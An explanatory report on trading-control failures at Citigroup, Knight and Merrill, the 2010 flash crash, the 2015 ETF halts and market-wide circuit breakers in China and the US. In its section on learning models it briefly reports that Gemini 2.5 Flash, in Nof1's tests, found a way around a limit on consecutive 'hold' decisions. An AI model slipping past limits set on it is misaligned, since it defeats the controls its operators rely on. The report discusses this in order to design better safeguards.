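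Frequent warnings may have taught traders to override them. After a smaller error on the same desk in November 2020, a trader said that the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. Citigroup's internal auditors had reported three months earlier that nobody monitored how traders in its European business overrode soft blocks.

Warnings to other staff also failed to stop the orders. CitiSmart generated 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, but the team that normally monitored them was on leave. The covering team did not escalate the alerts, and while the market fell, it called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, e-mailed the covering team at 9:31, some 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

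Knight's software did not enforce its $2 million limit, so someone had to notice the breach and act on it. Citigroup's soft limits detected the breach automatically but left the decision to a person, who might be hurried, distracted or used to false alarms. A hard block stops an order without anyone having to decide at the time. Citigroup's New York desk had had one for the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the whole basket.

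Hard blocks can cause losses if they stop only part of a trade. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required buying and selling the same number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected. They split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction without the matching sale. The order pushed up the price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A block on one order should therefore also hold any order meant to offset it.

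### One limit for orders of every size

Citigroup had a hard block on orders above $2 billion per stock, but 291 of the 349 orders still passed the order-entry system. The basket was about 7,700 times too large, so an order exceeded the limit only if it was meant to be worth more than roughly $260,000. The average order was meant to be worth about $166,000.

A single limit for a whole desk has to allow the desk's largest legitimate order, so the smaller the intended order, the larger the error that can pass. After the incident, Citigroup added a hard block of $4 billion on the total value of a basket in London. One extra zero on a $58 million basket makes it $580 million, which still passes, while two make it $5.8 billion, which the block cancels. An intended $1 million basket could be 4,000 times too large and still pass.

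A much lower limit on every basket, such as a few hundred million dollars, could also have interfered with ordinary business, because the client's trade that morning gave the desk an exposure of about $1.1 billion. One solution is to set a low hard limit for each trader or type of order and have a second person approve exceptions. Another is to make the limit depend on the stock. Citigroup already had a hard block at 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The same block on the trader's orders would have stopped every one of them. Citigroup added it on 13 May 2022, a week after cutting the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

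Merrill Lynch, another large broker, had limits that were too loose for most of its orders. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) gives the example of a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, which allowed a single order to equal about 63 days of normal trading. For some strategies, Merrill had a limit of 25 million shares, which it cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. The SEC found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

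In one of these cases, Merrill used the wrong algorithm for an order to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys. The price fell by more than 99% in under two seconds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. A Merrill representative told Fox Business that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances and that the firm knew of no clients harmed (*Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*).

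Even a limit based on daily volume can miss an order that trades too fast. In May 2013, a Merrill trader had an order to sell shares of the oil company Anadarko equal to about 12% of average daily volume, well below Citigroup's soft limit of 30%. Near the close, the trader worried that part of the order was stuck and sent another order for 150,000 shares using an aggressive algorithm. Markets Media reports that the price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of trading. A limit on the number of shares sold per minute, or on how far an order may trade from the last price, addresses this risk more directly than a limit on order size.

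### Limits that weakened over time

A sensible limit can also become less useful later. CitiSmart suspended an order when the stock's price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, and did not review it until after the 2022 error. At 15%, the rule suspended only eight of the erroneous orders. Both regulators concluded that a 5% threshold would have reduced the sales, though probably not to zero, since the rule takes effect only after the price has moved. The index fell by about 4%, so some of the stocks may never have moved 5%.

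People can loosen limits without anyone else noticing. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup traders made about 985 changes, including 31 increases, to the maximum trade size in a system that quoted prices to clients. Each change required a committee's approval, but the traders did not know this and never asked for it.

Software changes can remove a limit. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A bug also disabled the check for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock, and it had generated more than a million by the time staff stopped it. The exchange spotted the problem first. Citigroup's monitoring received no alert because the disabled check also generated the alerts.

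This closely resembles the fault at Knight, where changing one part of the router had removed the stop from another. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time and never followed an order through all of them. A firm can find such gaps by sending a deliberately excessive order through a test copy of the whole chain after every software change and checking that the order is blocked.

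### Lessons for learning models

Knight's losses came from old hand-written code, and Citigroup's came from a typing error followed by a conventional execution algorithm. Neither case involved a learning model, but several of the lessons still apply to a trading agent because most of the failures were in the software and procedures around the orders.

The last check should come after every component that can create or change an order. Knight checked orders before they reached the router, and the router then multiplied them. In a trading agent, the code that converts the model's answer into an order can also introduce errors, so checking the answer alone is not enough. The check also has to be active. Knight's $2 million limit had no effect, like a validation function that a developer writes for an agent but never calls.

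Code can also compare an order with its stated purpose. If a model's stated goal is to sell $58 million of an index but its order is for 58 million units, a program can multiply the units by an independently obtained price and reject the order. The program should also reject the order if the price is missing. Citigroup's system instead substituted −1 for the missing price and let the trader continue.

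A soft block is a poor control for an agent that can dismiss it. In Nof1's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash found a way around a limit on consecutive "hold" decisions. Sending every warning to a person could repeat the problem of Citigroup's 711 alerts, so the agent's owner should reserve human approval for a few unusual orders and leave the rest to hard limits.

When something goes wrong, staff should stop the orders before they look for the cause. Knight's attempted repair shows why returning to an earlier version is no substitute for a stop. An earlier version of a model may be incompatible with the current prompts, data or order format, and the combination may be untested.

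Replacing a model can also make existing limits too loose or too tight. In one Alpha Arena contest, Qwen made nine times as many trades as Grok 4.20 under the same prompt. A limit on orders per hour that suited Qwen could let a faulty Grok agent trade at nine times its normal rate without triggering it. The owner needs to review the limits whenever the model changes, even if the rest of the system stays the same.

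The comparison with Knight is weakest on testing. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 with a single order could have exposed the fault, because the code kept sending orders after any parent order was complete. A language model can handle thousands of test orders correctly and still make a mistake on one that differs only in its wording.

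## Trading halts on 6 May 2010 and 24 August 2015

At Knight and Citigroup, most of the firms' limits did not stop the faulty orders. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, automatic stops at many trading firms worked as designed, but so many took effect at once that some US shares had almost no buyers and traded at one cent. US exchanges then introduced a new system of halts, which paused trading nearly 1,300 times on 24 August 2015. These pauses made many investment funds harder to price.

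### A sell program that followed volume

On the afternoon of 6 May, the main US share indices were already more than 4% below the previous day's close when they dropped another 5% to 6% in a few minutes. They rebounded almost as quickly and closed about 3% down.

The sharp fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

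The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The company's previous sale of this size combined some manual trading with algorithms that also accounted for price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly. They seldom hold a net position of more than 3,000 to 4,000 contracts. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m., when the E-Mini fell about 3%. With few other buyers, they began trading contracts with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

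The sell program counted all of this trading as volume. With a 9% target, it would respond to 27,000 contracts of volume by selling another 2,430. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left in the market. Buy orders had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion at 2:30, so the program was already larger than all the visible demand before it started.

A simple stop condition, such as pausing the program once the E-Mini had fallen 2%, could have limited the damage because it would have taken effect before the worst of the crash. A cap on sales relative to the buy orders still in the market would have addressed the problem more directly.

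### How prudent pauses removed the buyers

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares by buying the cheap futures and selling the corresponding shares or funds. At about 2:45, automated systems at many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares paused because prices had moved beyond preset thresholds.

Each firm had good reasons to pause. If a program's data shows a share falling from $40 to $30 in a minute, the new price may be a bargain or an error, and the firms told investigators that their main concern was the integrity of their data. Staff also had to check losses, position limits and whether their systems could handle the volume. Because so many kinds of securities were falling at once, some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

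Firms also risked having their trades cancelled. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 and immediately sells them at $38, for a profit of $23,000. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the firm is short 1,000 shares. If it has to buy them back at $40, it ends up with a $2,000 loss instead. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled all trades at prices 60% or more away from their 2:40 p.m. level, but nobody knew that cut-off during trading.

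The harm came from many firms pausing at the same time. If ten firms each bid for 1,000 shares near $40, a sale of 3,000 shares has little effect on the price. If nine of them pause, the first 1,000 shares sell near $40 and the other 2,000 sell at whatever bids remain. On 6 May the remaining bids included stub quotes, which were as low as a cent. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a security, posted these quotes to meet their obligation to quote a price at all times and never expected anyone to trade at them.

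A risk manager who tested only one firm's pause would not have found the risk of many firms pausing together. The firms were watching the same falling prices, so their pauses were far from independent. If ten firms each had an independent 5% chance of pausing at a given moment, the chance of all ten pausing together would be about one in ten trillion.

After the automatic pauses, some firms returned with smaller orders or wider gaps between their buying and selling prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few securities, as volume had risen nearly tenfold. Firms that usually filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, which added to the selling there. Many of these orders were stop-loss orders that the price falls had triggered.

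Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. on 6 May 2010, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were executed at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. Some were at a cent and others at $100,000, because both sell and buy orders were matched with stub quotes. Yet more than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price. Most securities had returned to reasonable prices by about 3:00, once firms had checked their data and resumed trading.

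### Five seconds without trading

By then the E-Mini had been recovering for nearly 15 minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic stop logic function had paused trading in it for five seconds.

Stop logic checks whether stop-loss orders could trigger one another in a chain. Suppose the E-Mini is at 1,060 and traders have left orders to sell if it falls to 1,059, 1,057 and 1,055. If there are few buyers, the first sale could push the price down to the next trigger, and so on. According to IFM's *Flash Crash* (2011), the function pauses the market when such orders would otherwise trade below a permitted range. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange does not match them.

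When an exchange pauses trading, sell orders have to wait and new bids can build up before the next trade, whereas a pause by a single market maker removes its bids while other people's sell orders can still trade. The CFTC and SEC found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during the five-second pause. The price stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and began to rise shortly afterwards.

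CME Group credits the pause with helping the recovery. In its account, the E-Mini reopened with a bid at 1,056.50 and rallied to 1,097, while shares, which had no such pause, kept falling after the futures had stopped. This comparison is useful but comes from the exchange that designed the pause. A pause triggered by steep, short falls will often occur near the lowest price even if it has no effect. The timing is consistent with the pause ending the fall, but one event cannot show how long the fall would have lasted without it.

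### The dispute over the cause

The sell program's share of the blame is disputed. Between 2:32 and 2:45 it sold about 35,000 contracts, which was more than the total net sales of about 30,000 by investors other than intermediaries. But other investors sold at least 45,000 contracts in the same 13 minutes, and the program sold its remaining 40,000 or so after the price had reached its low, mostly while the market was rising.

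*The Flash Crash*, a presentation by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues based on the trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The traders could still have made it worse, since they sold as prices fell and their trades with each other raised the volume that the sell program followed.

In April 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the E-Mini, including on the day of the crash. He had used spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel before they traded, to create a false impression of supply or demand. According to the charges, he had sell orders worth roughly $170 million to $200 million in the market on the day of the crash and withdrew them shortly before the steepest fall. These orders may have discouraged buyers. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016, but his plea does not establish how much of the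 crash he caused.

The firms' pauses played the same role whatever started the fall in futures. Shares could trade at a cent only because almost all the serious bids were gone.

### Limit Up-Limit Down

Exchanges already had some halts for individual shares in May 2010, but these differed between exchanges. For instance, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in volatile shares, while other exchanges could continue trading them.

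In June 2010 the SEC approved a common rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes (*Order Granting Accelerated Approval to Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Trading Pauses*, Federal Register, 2010). According to the securities trading magazine The TRADE, from 6 December market makers also had to keep their quotes within 8% of the best price in the market, or within 20% near the open and close. For a $40 share, the 8% rule puts the lowest permitted bid at about $36.80 instead of one cent.

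The June rule was prone to false halts because it took effect only after a trade. One mistaken trade at $35 could stop trading in a $40 share for five minutes. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, cited this problem as a reason to consider price bands, according to InvestmentNews' *Stricter rules may be needed for high-frequency traders*. Bands would prevent the mistaken trade and let other trading continue.

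The SEC approved the bands, called Limit Up-Limit Down, in 2012, and exchanges began to phase them in the following year. The system works in four steps:

1. It calculates a reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The reference changes only when the new average differs from the old one by at least 1%.
2. It sets a band around that price. For large companies' shares and some heavily traded funds priced above $3, the band is 5% in each direction. For most others above $3 it is 10%. In 2015 the bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day and the last 25.
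3. If the lowest selling price falls to the lower edge of the band and finds no buyer, the security enters a limit state. The same happens if the highest buying price reaches the upper edge and finds no seller.
4. If the limit state lasts 15 seconds, trading pauses on all exchanges for five minutes. The exchange that lists the security then tries to reopen it with an auction.

For a large company's share with a reference price of $40, the band runs from $38 to $42. Suppose that at 11:00:00 the lowest offer is $38 and the highest bid is $37.60. Nobody can trade at $37.60 because it is outside the band. If buyers take all the shares offered at $38 within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, trading pauses from 11:00:15 until at least 11:05:15.

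Under this rule, a $40 share could not have traded at one cent on 6 May. But the bands limit only how fast a price moves, because the reference price follows it down. A share that falls steadily by 1% a minute stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or slightly further below the reference price when that lags. It would not reach a 5% band, yet it would lose 45% of its value in an hour.

### Nearly 1,300 pauses in one day

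The first severe test of the bands came on Monday, 24 August 2015. Fears about China's economy had caused a worldwide sell-off, and US shares opened sharply lower. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015) reports that the market functioned for most of the day despite very heavy trading. Most of the trouble came in the first hour. The paper comes from BlackRock, which sells many of the affected funds.

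Most of the halts were in exchange-traded products, mainly exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like a company's but represent a basket of investments. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* gives a total of 1,278 halts, all in 327 of these products. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in ETFs, or about 85% of the day's total. The two figures are compatible if 1,278 was the total for all securities and about 1,090 of those halts were in funds. That would average 3.3 halts for each of the 327 products, or nearly 17 minutes without trading.

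An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders profit from any gap. If a fund costs $47 and its holdings are worth $48, a trader can buy the fund and sell the shares it holds. To do this, the trader needs current prices for those shares and must be able to sell them. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many NYSE-listed shares opened late and price bands triggered pauses in others, so traders could not rely on having current prices or being able to sell.

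For example, a fund worth $50 a share at the previous close might hold equal dollar amounts of 100 stocks. Eighty-five of the stocks have fallen by 6%, and the other 15 are not trading. If those 15 have not changed in value, the fund is worth $47.45. If they have fallen by 30%, it is worth $45.20. A market maker who would normally quote prices a cent or two apart now has to allow for a range of $2.25. It also cannot sell the 15 stocks that aren't trading to hedge a purchase of the fund, and the fund itself might be paused before the market maker can sell it again. It therefore bids low or stops bidding.

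On the morning of 24 August 2015, IVV fell much further than SPY, even though both funds track the S&P 500 and their holdings are very well known.

The bands could then delay the recovery by halting trading even as the price became more accurate. Suppose a fund worth $50 has dropped to $35 because there are few bids, and its band is 10%. Buyers return, but the price can rise only to $38.50 before trading pauses again. If each auction reopens the fund at the upper edge of the last band, the next limits are $42.35 and about $46.60. The fund can trade at $50 only after three pauses, which take more than 15 minutes in all.

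An auction collects orders before setting a price, so in principle it could return the fund to $50 in one step. But exchanges also limited how far an auction could move the price, and their procedures differed. National Law Review's *Research Note* (2016) lists these differences among the issues in *Equity Market Volatility*, the SEC staff's later study of the day.

It is less clear how much of the volatility the rules caused. The TRADE reports that, according to the SEC's study, opening procedures and trading regulations made the volatility worse. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC’s August 24 Data Dump*, describes the same study as factual, with little conjecture and no policy recommendations. Prices fell first, and without the bands some funds might have traded even lower.

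### Changes to opening and reopening

The exchanges kept the bands but changed how they start and how trading resumes. One change in 2016 was to the first reference price of the day. Previously, if a security opened without a trade, the reference price was the midpoint between the first bid and the first offer. For a fund that closed at $50 and opened with a bid of $20 and an offer of $50, that was $35. With the doubled 20% band, the fund could trade only between $28 and $42, so it could not trade at a sensible price of $48. Under the new rule, the reference price in such cases is the previous close, which gives a range of $40 to $60.

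Further changes, in force from late 2017, dealt with how trading reopens after a pause. Previously, if the listing exchange had not reopened a security after ten minutes, other exchanges could resume trading without it. They now have to wait for the listing exchange's auction. If the auction cannot match the orders within its price limits, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and widens the limits. This makes a single auction more likely to produce a realistic price, but a pause can last longer.

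Later the exchanges also removed the doubled bands at the open. A narrower band prevents more bad trades but is easier to reach, so this change depends on a sound reference price.

### What the halts measured

The halts on both days responded to prices or orders, but they differed in how closely they matched the underlying problem.

| Halt | What it measured | Main problem | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
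| Firms' own pauses, 2010 | Large price moves or suspicious data | Too few buyers | Removed more buyers |
| CME's stop logic, 2010 | Whether stop-loss orders could push the price too far | Too few buyers | Gave buyers time to return |
| Price bands, 2015 | A fund's price against its own recent average | Fund prices far from the value of their holdings | Blocked extreme trades but interrupted recoveries |

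The price bands could not distinguish a fund that had fallen with its holdings from one that had fallen for lack of buyers. They could also miss a wrong price that stayed steady, since a fund that traded at $35 for five minutes would have a reference price of $35 whatever its holdings were worth. Comparing the fund's price with the value of its holdings would normally separate these cases, but the comparison would have been unreliable when it was needed on 24 August because many of the holdings were not trading.

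The index-wide circuit breaker measured the fall of the S&P 500 from its previous close. It did not trigger on 24 August because the index never fell by the required 7%.

For the firms in 2010, it was most useful to distinguish bad data from a real fall in prices. A program can compare its prices with a second, independent feed. If the two disagree, a full stop is sensible. If they agree, the firm could reduce the size of its bids instead of withdrawing them. In the earlier example, if all ten firms had cut their bids from 1,000 shares to 300, there would still have been buyers for all 3,000 shares. But keeping those bids in place would have required each firm to accept some risk, and a stop designed only to protect the firm gives it no reason to do that.

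## Market-wide halts in China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

A market-wide circuit breaker pauses trading in all shares when an index moves by a set amount, unlike the price bands of August 2015, which paused one security at a time. China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016. It closed the market early on two of its first four trading days, and China then suspended it. The US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the exchanges reviewed it and recommended keeping its thresholds.

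Many commentators blamed the Chinese closures on a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell early, pushing the index down to the threshold. The evidence for this effect is mixed, and much depends on whether traders expect a short pause or the end of the trading day.

### Four trading days in China

Between June and August 2015 the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45%. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) responded with a circuit breaker that took effect on 1 January 2016. If the index moved 5% from its previous close in either direction, trading in shares and index futures stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

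The index reached both thresholds on 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the times of the halts in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*.

| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading pauses | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
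| Index down 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Normal closing time | 3:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. |

On 4 January 2016, Chinese stocks took more than two hours of trading to fall 5%, then about six minutes to fall another two percentage points. On 7 January there were only 14 minutes of trading, reportedly the shortest trading day ever in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

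After the first closure, regulators defended the rule and said that investors needed time to adapt, according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). The CSRC suspended the rule on the evening of 7 January. It said the rule had amplified volatility instead of reducing it, according to *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

The second falls may have been so fast because investors rushed to sell, but there are other possible explanations. Sell orders can build up during a pause and reach the market together when it reopens. Investors also had reasons to sell that were unrelated to the rule, since share prices in Hong Kong, where it did not apply, were also down 7% since the start of the year.

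The two thresholds were also so close together that the index could easily have reached the second by chance. An index that is already down 5% has to fall another 2.1% from its current level to reach the 7% threshold. If it moves like a random walk with a standard deviation of 3% over the rest of the day, the chance of this is 48%, even if no trader reacts to the rule. This is because a random walk is twice as likely to touch a level during the day as to end the day beyond it.

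### Why traders might sell early

The standard account of the magnet effect is Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, some traders must trade for reasons unrelated to the value of the shares, such as a fund that needs cash to repay its investors. A large sale pushes the price down, so these traders normally spread their orders over the model's two trading periods. If a halt might prevent trading in the second period, they sell more in the first. In the model, this makes prices more variable and a halt more likely.

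A simplified calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a fund has to sell 10,000 shares, and selling *n* shares in one period costs it *n*²/10,000 dollars through lower prices. Selling everything at once costs $10,000, while selling half in each period costs $5,000. Suppose also that the market closes before the second period with probability *h*, and that each share left unsold then costs the fund $2. The cheapest plan is to sell this many shares in the first period:

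10,000 / (2 − *h*)

The fund sells 5,000 shares in the first period if there is no risk of a closure, 6,667 if the risk is 50%, and 9,091 if it is 90%. When many funds do this, their extra sales lower the price and raise the risk of a closure, *h*, which gives every fund a reason to sell even more.

A program that minimises trading costs would follow the same plan without any panic if it took the published threshold into account. But the result depends on the $2 penalty. A 15-minute pause usually costs a fund little because it can sell later the same day, while an early close leaves it holding the shares overnight.

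### Investors who borrow

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found a magnet effect in a model without forced sellers. The model has one stock, a riskless bond and two investors who see the same news but disagree about how fast the stock's eventual payout will grow. One investor has correct beliefs, while the other becomes more optimistic after good news and more pessimistic after bad. Both maximise the expected logarithm of their final wealth, so neither will accept any risk of losing everything. If the price falls by a set fraction, the stock market closes until the payout.

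While the market is open, the more optimistic investor can borrow to buy extra shares, knowing they can be sold if the price falls. After a closure, the investor cannot sell, and a large enough loss on borrowed money could wipe the investor out. The optimist therefore has to sell shares and repay the loan by the time the market closes. The pessimist has to be willing to hold those shares, so the price at closure depends only on what the pessimist thinks they are worth.

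For example, suppose the optimist values the stock at $100 and the pessimist at $90. In an open market, the price is roughly the average of their valuations, weighted by wealth, so it is about $99 if the pessimist has a tenth of the wealth and about $95 if the pessimist has half. When the circuit breaker closes the market, the price is $90 in both cases. The circuit breaker therefore causes a larger fall when the pessimist has less of the wealth.

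The optimist starts to cut borrowing before the market reaches the threshold. The model predicts lower prices throughout the day, higher volatility near the threshold, and a greater chance of reaching it than in the same market without a circuit breaker. As a benefit, it predicts that very large gaps between the day's highest and lowest prices become less common. In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) conclude that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

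The model also implies that price records from before a circuit breaker existed understate how often it will trigger, so a regulator who relies on them may set the threshold too tight. Even those records should have been a warning in China, where, according to BOFIT, the rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015 alone.

### A laboratory test

Researchers can run small experimental markets with and without a circuit breaker, a comparison they can't make for January 2016. In *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers*, Ackert, Church and Jayaraman (1999) ran nine markets of eight traders each. Nearly all of the 72 traders were master's students. They traded certificates that paid three uncertain dividends, one after each three-minute trading period, and kept a tenth of their trading profits.

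Three of the markets had no halts, three paused for 30 seconds when a halt occurred, and three closed for the rest of the period. If a price moved between 5% and 10% from a reference value, the experimenter drew a card that gave a 50% chance of a halt. The chance was 90% for larger moves.

Traders who faced a possible closure made 2.56 trades per minute while the market was open, compared with 1.87 in the markets with pauses and 1.85 in those without halts. In a questionnaire afterwards, traders in the closure markets often said they had hurried. No one in the markets with pauses said so, and several said a pause gave them time to think.

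The experiment supports the first half of the magnet effect, in which people trade sooner because the market might close. It does not support the second half, because prices were no further from the certificates' expected value in the closure markets than in the others. But halts in the experiment could follow price rises as well as falls, so both buyers and sellers had a reason to hurry, whereas in a crash most of the people in a hurry are sellers. The traders also had no borrowed money at risk, so the experiment did not test the mechanism in Chen and colleagues' model.

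Magnani and Munro ran another experiment, reported in *Dynamic runs and circuit breakers*, to test whether a pause helps investors who are tempted to join a run. Subjects received news over time about the true state of the market. Pauses could improve results when the news was reliable, but could make behaviour worse when it was unreliable.

### Evidence from futures prices

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index approached the 5% threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but a further price fall did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. Traders' demand for immediate trades also rose near the threshold, while the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly.

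In the ten trading days before China's circuit breaker took effect, the main CSI 300 futures contract had 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes. In the four days it was in force, the contract had 10 jumps in 624 minutes, compared with about three at the earlier rate. The average jump also grew from 0.08% to 0.21%. In a comparison period when the index fell far enough to trigger a circuit breaker but none was in place, jumps were not significantly more likely near the 5% level.

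This is some evidence of a magnet effect, but ten jumps is a very small sample, and the contrast with the comparison period could be chance. The study also excludes all prices after the first halt on each day, so it cannot explain the fall from 5% to 7%, the part of the episode that most resembles a rush to sell.

Chen and his co-authors ran a larger test using US E-Mini futures prices from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached a threshold, and large falls became more likely than large rises. This matches the model's predictions. But an index close to a 7% threshold has also just fallen by nearly 7%, and markets tend to be volatile after such a fall even without a circuit breaker. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare these falls with similar ones in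 a market where no halt was approaching.

### Four halts in March 2020

The United States has had market-wide circuit breakers since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% in one day. The exchanges first defined the thresholds in index points, so each threshold became a smaller percentage fall as the index rose. A fall of 250 points was 12% in 1988. By 27 October 1997 the exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.5%. The Dow reached that threshold at 2:36 p.m. that day, and trading paused for 30 minutes. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the index had reached the second threshold, at 550 points, and the market closed early.

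SEC staff concluded that the thresholds had been far too low. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, starting at 10%, and adopted the current S&P 500 thresholds after the flash crash of 2010:

- At a fall of 7%, trading pauses for 15 minutes.
- At 13%, it pauses for another 15 minutes.
- At 20%, it ends for the day.

In the United States, the 7% and 13% thresholds halt trading only before 3:25 p.m., and each can do so only once a day. All four halts in March 2020 were at the 7% threshold. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes the halts in detail.

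| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

In each of the 2020 US halts, more than 9,000 securities stopped trading on the stock exchanges. Futures trading stopped about a minute later because CME staff learned of each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during those delays.

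The working group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. It drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold because the index never came near it. The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms.

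Its conclusion is reasonable, but March 2020 was a poor test. On 9, 12 and 16 March, S&P 500 futures had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5% before the stock market opened. The index was then down 7% within six minutes of the open, and on 16 March within about a second. Most of each fall reflected overnight news, so traders had little time to sell in anticipation of a halt. The index approached the threshold gradually during the day only on 18 March. Price movements after a halt are also weak evidence of whether traders had hurried to sell before it.

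The same problem affects the group's finding that the halts calmed the market. Share prices are usually most volatile just after the open, when three of the four halts occurred, so volatility might have declined after those three anyway.

Other studies disagree on some details. *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study from the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, and that trading costs fell on average after trading resumed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did purchases of the hardest-hit shares. It concluded that the halts helped overall. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as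 the decline approached 7%, but noted that it was hard to know what would have happened without the rule.

Hui Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the S&P 500 approached the threshold, so the market would probably have kept working without the halts. If he is right, all four were false halts, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

### Why the outcomes differed

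The distance between the first pause and the early close is the clearest difference between the two countries.

| | US, October 1997 | China, January 2016 | US, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause | 30 minutes at 4.5% | 15 minutes at 5% | 15 minutes at 7% |
| Early close | 7.1% | 7% | 20% |
| Further fall needed | 2.6 points | 2 points | 13 points |
| Time from reopening to early close | 24 minutes | About 6 minutes; about 1 minute | Not reached |

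In the United States in March 2020, a seller who waited through the first pause risked, at worst, another 15-minute pause unless the index fell a further 13 percentage points. In China, a further fall of two points could leave a seller who waited unable to sell until the next day. The spacing between thresholds also affects the chance of a second halt when traders ignore the thresholds. Under the same random-walk assumptions as before, an index that is down 7% has a 3% chance of reaching a 13% loss by the end of the day, while an index that is down 5% has a 48% chance of reaching 7%.

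Normal volatility probably explains part of the difference. The S&P 500 had fallen 7% below its previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four in March 2020, whereas the Chinese rule would have stopped trading 20 times in one summer, so a Chinese investor had more reason to expect that an ordinary bad day would end in a halt. The length of the first pause does not explain the difference, because it was 15 minutes in both countries.

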